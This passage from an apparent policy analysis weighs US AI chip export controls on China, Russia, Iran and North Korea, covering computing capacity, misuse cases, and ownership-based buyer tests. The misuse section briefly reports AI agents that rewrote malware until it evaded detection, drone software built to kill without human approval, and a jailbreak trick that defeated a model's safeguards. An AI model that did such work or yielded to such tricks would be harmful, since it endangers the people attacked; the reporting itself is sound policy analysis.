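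The shipments coincided with the surge in Indian exports that ended that September. The declared price works out at about $270,000 per AI server, roughly what such machines cost elsewhere at the time, so it includes no apparent mark-up like those Russia paid on bearings, though middlemen may have added their own later. Bloomberg identified the Russian buyers as trading companies, so it is unclear who uses the servers now.

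Evidence for Iran is weaker. In July 2025 US prosecutors charged an Iranian businessman with sending computer processors and railway signaling equipment to Iran through companies in the United Arab Emirates, but the processors were not the kind of AI chip used to train large models. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five prosecutions over Nvidia hardware, all allegedly bound for China. Because the article is about smuggling to China, it doesn't rule out shipments to Iran.

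### Computing capacity and models

Russia bought many of its known AI chips before the war. In 2021 Yandex, its largest internet company, announced three supercomputers with a total of 3,776 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Each A100 has a TPP of 4,992, for a total of about 18.8 million, equivalent to about 1,200 H200s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country about 50,000 H200s. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and the other main Russian AI developer, had a machine with more than 700 A100s.

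The servers from India could have added more than seven times the computing power of Yandex's three machines. Estimates based on announced supercomputers are therefore unreliable, because a single undisclosed purchase can add more computing power than all of them combined. Even with the servers from India, Russia would still be far behind the leading American companies. xAI, for example, had about 200,000 AI chips at its Memphis site by 2025.

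Russia can't make up the difference with domestic production. TSMC stopped manufacturing the Russian-designed Elbrus and Baikal processors after the invasion, and Russian factories are more than a decade behind TSMC's. Controls came closest to stopping supply with these processors, because Russia had no other manufacturer for them.

Russian companies have nevertheless produced large models. In November 2025 Sberbank released the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview. The model has 702 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and uses 36 billion of them at a time. Sberbank says it trained the model from scratch. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released earlier that year, partly from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model.

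Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, dates from 2021. Iranian officials gave its speed as 0.56 quadrillion operations per second. If that figure refers to the 64-bit arithmetic usually used to rank supercomputers, a single server with eight H200s has about the same peak speed. Iran may have bought much more computing power since then. One of its Persian-language models, Dorna, is adapted from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta released for download.

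North Korea showed what appears to be its first AI chatbot in November 2026. It answers questions in Korean and English, according to an analysis by the website 38 North relayed in Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). The News International's *North Korea unveils 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026) reports that Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company developed it. An on-screen notice limits users to science and technology and forbids political questions (Harrison Dupré, *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*, 2026). A television demonstration is not enough to reliably judge the model's size or abilities, or whether its developers trained it themselves.

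The hardware evidence is just as slight, and too weak to support a credible estimate of North Korea's AI computing capacity. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* cites a South Korean institute's finding that North Korean researchers used Nvidia gaming cards. The article calls the card an "RTX 2700", a model Nvidia never sold and probably an error for the RTX 2070 from 2018. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* reports concern that North Korea could rent computing power through shell companies, but gives no proof that it has.

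### Training a large model and running a small one

A rough calculation shows why quantity matters so much for training. The time needed is:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × 0.4)

The formula multiplies by 0.4 because chips reach only about 40 percent of their peak speed in a large training run. An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and an H100's is about 989 trillion. The table applies the formula to Yandex's three machines and to the servers from India, assuming that each group of chips could work as a single system and that every server from India held eight H100s.

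| Model | Operations used in training | On 3,776 A100s | On 8,888 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, April 2024) | 7 × 10²³ | 18 days | 2.4 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 4 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 34 years | 4.5 years |

The figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. The next figure comes from Meta, and the one for Grok 4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

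Russia could therefore train a small model with chips it bought legally before the war. The diverted servers could have trained a model to match the largest Llama model of 2024 in a few months, so one gap in the controls can matter a great deal. But matching Grok 4 would have taken years, and the leading companies would have had more advanced models by then.

Russia could probably have afforded more AI chips. At the declared price of the servers from India, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.4 billion, and Sberbank made a profit of roughly $17 billion in 2024. Its chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that AI chips were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. This suggests that limited supply held Russia back, though a shortage of engineers, many of whom left after the invasion of Ukraine, may have too.

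Running a small model takes so little hardware that limits on quantity hardly matter. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an RTX 2070, which has 8 gigabytes of memory. Russia already uses AI hardware of this scale in weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a palm-sized computer that can run AI software without a data center. To keep such devices out of Russian drones, the coalition would have to stop nearly every sale of a cheap commercial product, and it has not managed to do that with bearings or ordinary chips.

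## Should the four states be treated alike

There are four arguments for putting China, Russia, North Korea and Iran on one AI list. The first is that each government would do serious harm with better AI. The second is that technology that reaches one of them may reach the others. The third is that US law already groups them, and a shared list avoids singling out China. The fourth is that adding the other three to a list written for China costs little, because American companies already sell so little to them.

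Supporters of the AI bills seldom make this argument themselves. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, notes that the bill covers "countries of concern", but its reasons for supporting the bill are about China. It cites Chris McGuire's estimate that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. It comes closest to giving a reason for a longer list when it quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who warned Congress about "an axis of totalitarian regimes", but the quotation doesn't name the regimes.

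Senators have also focused on China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren held a news conference to press for votes on the chip bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes them only on China, which Schumer said was getting "the technology it needs to win the AI race". Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons based their case on China when they introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act in December 2025. In these statements, none of the senators explained why the bills should also name Iran or North Korea.

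### Harm with better AI

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, and together these reports include cases from all four states. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026.

Anthropic links one hacking group that used Claude to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations with Claude's help, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it evaded them. The group also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the drones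 to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval.

In Iran, two units linked to the security agencies used 16 Claude accounts to build surveillance tools. One tool, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, collected the identities of social media users. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Another Iranian user compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces from public photographs and transponder data.

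The Chinese cases include electronic warfare software with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan. A local state security bureau also used Claude to write daily reports on dissidents abroad.

The best evidence on North Korea comes from other reports. Anthropic (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for their government. They seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that the company suspended 3,000 email accounts that such workers had created. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean hacking group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

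North Korea can also do great damage without advanced AI of its own. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, nearly four times what the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributed to North Korean hackers for the first nine months of 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers prepared for months, staged sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, according to a Futurism report (2026) on Binance's investigation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. A ban on selling chips to North Korea would therefore not have stopped the theft.

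These reports show that people in all four states misuse AI, but they are weaker evidence of how much more harm those people could do with better AI. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and each company sees mainly what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. In February 2026 CyberScoop reported that Google had seen no state group use its Gemini model to automate large parts of an attack.

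That objection is now somewhat weaker. The Russian hacking group in Anthropic's report automated much of its operation, and by November Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers increasingly using teams of autonomous AI agents.

The choice of these four states is harder to justify on the basis of misuse. Of the six weapons-related cases Anthropic describes, three were in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen and none in Iran or North Korea. The engineers in Yemen were working on several weapons, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Supporters can reply that a list doesn't have to cover every dangerous user to be worth having. But they then need another reason for choosing these states, such as their governments' hostility to the United States or their habit of helping one another.

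### What the four states share

The four states pass military technology to one another. Russia obtained the design of the Shahed drone from Iran and now builds its own version in Tatarstan. In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia had agreed to help North Korea start making such drones. If he was right, Russia agreed to pass on an Iranian design within about three years of first using it. North Korea has sent Russia missiles, shells and troops, and has received air defense systems.

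Some of their cooperation involves AI, though the known cases are modest:

- The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 includes AI among the fields for joint research.
- At the start of 2025 Vladimir Putin told his government and Sberbank to develop AI cooperation with China.
- In December 2022 BIS put export restrictions on Tiandy, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, partly for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods.
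- Yandex built one of its models partly from Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Technology can also pass through one of these countries without its government's help. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong for European goods, including German magnetometers. In briefings to a superior, the manager called the third country on the route a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

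The four governments are not close allies. Chinese companies charge Russia far more than they charge other customers for many restricted goods. China voted for the 2017 UN resolution that bars sales of computers to North Korea. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, neither Russia nor China sent forces to defend it.

The four states are most likely to share technology when the giver loses little by it. China can let Russia copy a model's weights and still have the model, but sending chips to Russia would leave fewer for Chinese labs, which are short of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The largest documented shipment of AI servers to Russia came through India, and no shipment of similar size from China has become public.

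The risk of sharing is therefore a better argument for restricting models than for restricting chips. It would be a stronger argument for restricting chips if China had plenty of them. Chips could also flow into China. If the United States barred Blackwell sales to China but allowed them to Russia, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to buy Blackwells from Russian middlemen.

### Existing law and singling out China

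Drafters can easily name all four states. Section 4872 already supplies a definition, and exporters already screen their customers for links to these countries.

The Justice Department's experience suggests that a program aimed only at China can raise concerns about bias at home. In 2018 the department started the "China Initiative" to prosecute espionage and theft of trade secrets. Critics said it put scientists of Chinese descent under suspicion. The department ended it in February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the cases, but that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department was biased.

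Listing other countries alongside China has limited diplomatic value, because much of the AI OVERWATCH Act is plainly about China and the Chinese government recognizes this. Roll Call quotes a Chinese statement that the chip bills and similar measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order".

Treating the four states alike would not give the United States much legal protection. China challenged the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that they were national security measures, which in its view the organization may not review. That defense doesn't depend on how many countries the controls name. The United States has singled out China before, for example in the 2023 order on outbound investment and the rule on supercomputers.

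### The cost of adding the other three

American companies exported about $143.5 billion in goods to China in 2024, according to the US Census Bureau. They exported roughly $0.5 billion to Russia, $0.1 billion to Iran and almost nothing to North Korea. Together, these three countries bought less than half a percent as much as China did. Even in 2021, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia bought only $6.4 billion in American goods, about 4 percent of China's total. Legal sales of advanced AI chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea are already close to zero.

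However, the ability to change policy later has value that present trade doesn't measure. A list may outlast the conditions that produced it, as the old computer tiers did. If one of the five countries named in AI OVERWATCH got a new government that wanted good relations with Washington, only Congress could take it off the list. Supporters can point out that the negotiated ban on the most powerful chips lasts only 18 months, which limits this loss of flexibility. The loss is greater under the parts of the bill with no end date.

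### Different aims

The United States restricts these states' access to AI mainly to slow China's development of leading models and to prevent crime, repression and sabotage by many kinds of users. Critics of putting all four states on one list can argue that a single rule may serve neither aim well.

Only China fits the first aim. Anthropic says in *2028* that it focuses on China because no other country besides the United States has well-funded, highly skilled labs competing at the frontier. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Washington would have to limit over several years how many advanced chips Chinese companies can use, though a few smuggled servers would make little difference.

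For crime and sabotage, a few users can matter a great deal. Iran's surveillance units used 16 Claude accounts, and the Russian drone team did its weapons work through one of its nine accounts. Chinese AI labs run much larger campaigns. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 in Alibaba's effort to copy the model's abilities. The company can detect such a campaign partly by its volume, but it can catch an Iranian engineer only by noticing what that person asks for.

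Limits on data center chips do little to stop hackers who use someone else's model. The thresholds in AI OVERWATCH are far too high to cover the palm-sized Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U drone. Banning fraudulent accounts, tracing stolen cryptocurrency and prosecuting suppliers are more direct ways to counter Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Supporters reasonably reply that a common list sets a minimum and that the bills don't require equal treatment in everything. BIS can still forbid Russia cheap electronics that it lets China buy, and the Treasury can keep its embargo on Iran. But if existing rules already provide most of the restrictions on Russia, North Korea and Iran, evidence that these countries misuse AI is a weak reason for putting them on a new chip list.

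Some proposals rely less on fixed lists of countries. The BLADE Act, for example, covers distillation attackers anywhere. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression, and Amodei hopes the whole world might eventually join. He also supports AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act as a first step, so he regards country lists as compatible with the coalition. He doesn't explain who would decide whether a country had met the standards, and that decision could be as political as the present lists.

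### Bargaining

Controls can be useful in negotiations if the other side believes Washington might lift them. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again as part of a deal on rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The earlier offer of passenger aircraft to Iran worked in a similar way. A president who couldn't offer chips to any of the four states would have less to bargain with.

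The magnet deal can also support the opposite conclusion. China had restricted its exports of rare earths, and the United States relaxed a chip control to restore the supply. If a president can lift a control, the other side has a reason to demand it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make a concession, because the other side then has no reason to press for it. Warren wants Congress to set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the Trump administration and China.

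Which argument is stronger depends on what the United States would get in return for the chips. If the main aim is to keep China from catching up, selling it advanced chips gives away the lead the controls protect, and there may be no concession that would justify the sale. Russia is much further behind, so a limited sale of chips might be acceptable in exchange for a settlement in Ukraine.

Given the UN ban, Washington loses little bargaining power with North Korea, and it can offer other concessions, such as relief from sanctions on coal and textiles.

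### Chinese suppliers

A country that can't buy American AI may buy or download Chinese AI instead. For chips, this danger is limited at present because Huawei can't meet demand at home, so any processors it sold to Russia or Iran would leave fewer for Chinese labs. Those sales would still earn Huawei money and give it experience with foreign customers.

Models are easier to replace, since many Chinese developers release theirs for download. If users switch to those models, safety is a concern as well as market share. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. American comparison models complied with 8 percent. Anthropic competes with these Chinese developers, but the government ran the tests.

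American companies also can't see what users do after they switch to other models. Anthropic discovered the Iranian naval handbooks because the person making them used Claude, so it could ban the account and warn the authorities. It couldn't have done either if that person had been running a downloaded model. The Chinese developer of the electronic warfare software was already using a private model alongside Claude.

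This is an argument against cutting off model access, which the chip bills don't do. It is also limited because a company may give a misuser months of useful help before detecting them.

### Ordinary users

Blocking a country's access to AI models affects students, doctors and small businesses as well as its government.

Existing blocks have not kept determined state users out. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, yet employees of three Iranian propaganda institutions reached it with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. A student in Isfahan could try the same methods, but would have less money and no institution to help.

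Unofficial access can be dangerous too. Anthropic found an Iranian hacker building malware pages disguised as tools for getting around censorship. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their passwords.

Supporters of restrictions can answer that ordinary Iranians are also the main victims when their government uses AI for surveillance. That is a reason to keep security agencies from using American models, but it doesn't justify blocking everyone in the country, especially if the agencies get access anyway.

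Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. A ban by country would stop all of these projects if it worked. Reviewing users individually could spare the ordinary projects, but it would cost more and lead to mistakes.

### Opponents of controls on China

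Some critics oppose the new restrictions even for China. In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, opposes AI OVERWATCH. Ottero's main arguments are that American chipmakers need foreign sales to pay for research, that bans help Chinese chipmakers by removing competitors, and that a congressional veto would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier. Ottero wants Congress to rely on hearings and classified briefings instead. The article doesn't mention Russia, Iran or North Korea and, like the bills' supporters, treats the dispute as one about China.

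The argument that losing sales would reduce research is weak for Nvidia. Ottero notes that leading American chipmakers earn about two thirds of their revenue abroad, but that figure includes sales to allies, which the bill would leave alone or make easier. In its fiscal year 2025, Nvidia spent more than $12 billion on research and made a profit of about $73 billion. China, including Hong Kong, supplied about $17 billion of its revenue, so Nvidia could have lost all of those sales without cutting its research. The sales at stake have since shrunk. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

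The claim that the controls help Chinese chipmakers is harder to dismiss. China's government has discouraged purchases of foreign chips, and a US ban would make that unnecessary. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and called the controls a failure. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before the controls began and would probably have tried to replace Nvidia anyway.

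The two sides also disagree about how far behind China is. Ottero gives American chips a "slight performance edge" over Huawei's, while FDD Action cites McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful. These assessments may differ partly because they measure different things. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, so its systems compare better than its individual processors. That helps customers who can get enough chips, but it doesn't help China if its factories can't make enough of them.

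The technology industry has objected most strongly to proposals to track chips. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, joined other industry groups in asking Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. The groups argued that foreign buyers would stop trusting American products if Washington seemed to control those products. The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML.

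These objections concern buyers and suppliers in friendly countries, so shortening the list of adversaries wouldn't answer them. A data center in Malaysia would have to account for its chips whether the list named China alone or all four states.

### Two shorter lists

The table compares two hypothetical lists to show the effect of including each country. It assumes that Congress passes the same chip restrictions under both lists and that existing embargoes stay in place.

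| Country | If the list names only China | If the list names only Russia, North Korea and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| China | Congress bans the most powerful chips | BIS decides, and a president can offer any chip |
| Russia | BIS keeps its policy of denial but can relax it | Congress bans the most powerful chips |
| Iran | Treasury and BIS controls remain, with room for licenses | Congress bans the most powerful chips |
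| North Korea | US and UN bans remain | Congress adds a ban to those already in force |

If the list named only China, nothing would change at first for the other three, because BIS would still refuse to license advanced chips for them. The omission would matter only if a president relaxed the controls, most plausibly for Russia. If a settlement in Ukraine included the sale of 10,000 B200s to Sberbank, for example, those chips could train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B in about seven weeks, by the same formula as before. Russia would still be well behind the leading American companies, but it would have far more computing power than its known prewar machines provide. It could also resell the chips to China.

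Congress could prevent this without putting Russia on the list permanently. It could require notice before BIS approved a large sale to any country in D:5, or let the Secretary of State designate Russia if a sale seemed likely. AI OVERWATCH already contains a similar power for countries it doesn't name.

Restricting the other three states but not China would abandon the sponsors' main purpose, because a president could offer China Blackwell chips and the H200 policy would continue. Russia, North Korea and Iran would face a stricter law, but China, a large neighbor or trading partner of each, could legally buy the chips they couldn't. The old China differential had the same weakness, since it restricted China more tightly than the Soviet Union, which could buy goods that China couldn't.

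Even a small leak of chips from China to Russia could matter. If China bought all the chips that the January 2026 rule allows and 1 percent of them reached Russia, Russia would receive the equivalent of about 9,000 H200s, slightly more chips than the servers from India could have held. American officials would have to find those chips among hundreds of thousands in China, where they have often struggled to get permission to inspect. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, so the risk is hypothetical for now, but it would return if sales resumed.

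## Who counts as a restricted user

When Congress or BIS restricts a country, sellers have to work out which buyers count as part of that country. A laboratory in Beijing clearly does, but it is harder to classify a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese owner, or a programmer who claims to live in Ohio and may be working for North Korea.

US rules classify buyers by location, headquarters, ownership, nationality, military ties and whether BIS has listed them by name. For AI chips, the main tests are where the buyer is located, where it is headquartered, and where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered. The U.S. Senate text of the AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same three tests. A buyer needs a license if any of these locations is in a country of concern.

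### Location and headquarters

In November 2023, BIS added the two headquarters tests, which closed most of the gap that a location test alone would leave. Under a location test alone, a German carmaker's research center in Shanghai would need a license for an H200, while a Chinese company could put thousands of them in a data center in Frankfurt without one.

The location of a buyer's headquarters can also exempt it from a license requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers there if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States.

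The location of a company's headquarters isn't always obvious. Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but their executives run them from Hangzhou and Shenzhen. A test based on the parent's place of registration would cover neither. The choice of test may matter for the negotiated defense bill, which RIA Novosti describes as covering companies located or registered in countries of concern. If that is the exact wording, and the bill has no separate test for parents, it might not cover a subsidiary that Tencent registered in Singapore. But RIA Novosti may have paraphrased "headquartered".

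Neither the Senate bill nor BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) defines "headquartered". In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. If BIS read "headquartered" the same way, a Chinese company couldn't avoid the test with only a mailing address abroad, but it could by moving its management, as the AI startup Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025.

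### The ultimate parent

Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Gothenburg, and the Chinese company Geely owns most of its shares. Swedish buyers normally need no license for AI chips, but Volvo Cars would need one because Geely has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

The test applies to Volvo Cars even if its Chinese parent, Geely, has no interest in the chips. The argument for such a blunt rule is that a parent can appoint a subsidiary's directors and tell them how to use its computers, and a US seller cannot know whether it will. The rule burdens ordinary foreign businesses with Chinese owners, but only for advanced chips and the computers built around them.

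The Diffusion Rule moved the test to a different section of the regulations in January 2025. After BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, some sellers were unsure whether the test still applied, until BIS said on May 31, 2026, that it had applied all along. BIS let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". Wise, Leonard and Young, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, advise in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that companies that may have violated the license requirement in the meantime should consider reporting themselves.

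### The Entity List

BIS can also restrict a company by name, wherever it is, by adding it to the Entity List, which BIS created in February 1997 to counter nuclear proliferation and has since widened. According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025), officials can list an organization if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

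The *Entity List FAQs* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explain that exporters need a license for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations when sending to some listed companies, but only for certain items when sending to others. BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial, though it notes that exporters can always apply.

The Entity List lets BIS restrict a dangerous company in a friendly country without restricting other companies there. But a listed company can do business under another name. BIS has traditionally applied a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listing covers a company's branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, and had added 84 more affiliates by August 2020. It listed Inspur Group, a leading Chinese maker of AI servers,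 in March 2023, but didn't list six of the group's subsidiaries until March 2025.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced the "legally distinct" standard with the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company that they owned at least 50 percent of, directly or through other companies. It also covered affiliates of companies on BIS's military end-user list and of some parties under Treasury sanctions.

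BIS illustrated the rule with four companies. Company A faces a presumption of denial and owns 35 percent of Company C. Company B gets case-by-case review and owns 15 percent of C. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule restricts C on A's stricter terms. C owns half of Company D, so the rule restricts D too.

The rule extended a listed company's restrictions to companies further down its ownership chain. It didn't automatically cover the listed company's parent, or sister companies that the parent owned separately, though BIS advised caution with parents. The rule didn't apply to companies in the United States, and foreign companies could ask for an exemption.

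BIS wanted to stop listed companies from getting around the rules by setting up new subsidiaries, and to avoid listing those subsidiaries one by one. Sellers would have had to do much of the work of identifying them. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that sellers could no longer rely on the government's combined screening list, because it didn't include the newly restricted affiliates.

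The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. On October 9, China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links the rule's suspension to those talks, in which China agreed to suspend its own restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) also describes an exchange between the two countries.

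In its suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS estimates that the pause would reduce license applications by 245 in a year. That is a small number for a rule that affects so many companies, possibly because sellers would rather drop a customer than apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Shortly before then, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until January 10, 2027, and it will come back then unless BIS extends the suspension again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the delay to the trade truce. China also announced that it would suspend its ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 US entities for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16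 U.S. entities* (2026).

For AI chips, the suspension makes little difference to most subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because the ultimate parent test already covers them. It matters more for less advanced goods, such as ordinary processors, and for subsidiaries of listed companies in countries outside Country Group D:5, such as Turkey.

### The Treasury's rule and Anthropic's

BIS modeled the Affiliates Rule on a Treasury rule for "blocked" parties, whose assets Americans must freeze. Since August 2014 the Treasury has treated a company as blocked if blocked parties together own at least 50 percent of it, even if the company isn't on any list. BIS chose the same threshold partly because many sellers already checked for it.

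In September 2025, the same month BIS issued its rule, Anthropic barred companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its products. The ban includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic said Chinese companies had been using its services through subsidiaries in other countries. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to develop rival ones through distillation.

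| | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Treasury rule | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose stakes count | Parties on BIS's Entity and military lists, and some sanctioned parties | Blocked parties | Companies headquartered in places Anthropic doesn't serve |
| Threshold | 50 percent or more | 50 percent or more | More than 50 percent |
| Different owners' stakes | Added together | Added together | Probably added together |
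| Control without a majority | A warning sign | Not enough on its own | Enough, if it comes from the ownership structure |
| Effect | Sales need a license | Americans must freeze assets and stop dealing with the company | No access to Anthropic's services |

The main difference is that the government rules count ownership only by particular owners whom officials have already judged dangerous, while Anthropic's policy counts ownership by Chinese companies regardless of their business. Most Chinese companies can therefore own subsidiaries without triggering either government rule, but Anthropic's policy applies to a Chinese restaurant chain's office in Singapore as well as to a military contractor's.

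A private company can write a broad rule quickly because it doesn't have to justify each refusal. Enforcing the rule is harder because customers who expect to be refused can hide who they are. Alibaba made a large effort to copy Claude in 2026, well after the ban.

### Control without majority ownership

A shareholder can have a lot of influence over a company with less than half its shares. In 2025 the Chinese state company Sinochem was the largest shareholder in Pirelli, the Italian tire maker, with about 37 percent. The Italian government limited Sinochem's say over Pirelli's management in 2023, which suggests the government thought a minority stake could bring control.

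None of the 50 percent tests would automatically cover Pirelli. Under the Affiliates Rule, a large minority stake or shared board members would be a "red flag" that obliges the seller to investigate. BIS could also add Pirelli to the Entity List by name. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would cover more companies like Pirelli but also more companies in which a listed investor has no real influence.

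A company can also control another through contracts. Many Chinese internet groups own few or no shares in the companies that hold their Chinese operating licenses, and control them through contracts instead. A seller who checks only the share register would miss the connection.

The Treasury's rule concerns ownership, but the department can ask for more than a smaller stake when an owner wants sanctions lifted. In January 2019 it removed sanctions from En+, a Russian energy and metals group, after the businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to below 45 percent. He also had to accept limits on his voting rights and changes to the board. He might still have run the company if he had only sold shares.

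### Military and intelligence users

Some buyers are restricted because of what they do. Under section 744.21 of the EAR, a "military end user" includes the armed forces, the national police and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, such as making or repairing weapons. The section covers China and Russia, among others, but applies only to a limited list of goods for China and to everything subject to the EAR for Russia.

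Section 744.22 is stricter. It requires a license for exports to military intelligence organizations in any of the four states, even for goods that are normally unrestricted, such as office printers.

These tests can restrict a dangerous buyer that is not on any list without restricting an ordinary Chinese hospital. But they depend on facts that a seller may be unable to establish. For example, a Chinese cloud company might rent the same servers to a game studio and a missile designer. The definition of a military user also includes national police forces, even when they want the equipment for routine work such as traffic management.

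BIS publishes a list of military end users, but a company that isn't on it can still be one. The Affiliates Rule covers subsidiaries of listed military end users but not those of unlisted ones.

### Nationality

Nationality matters mainly for deemed exports of technology and source code, for which the EAR use a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A disclosure abroad, such as when a company in Canada shows US technology to a Chinese employee, is a "deemed reexport" under the EAR.

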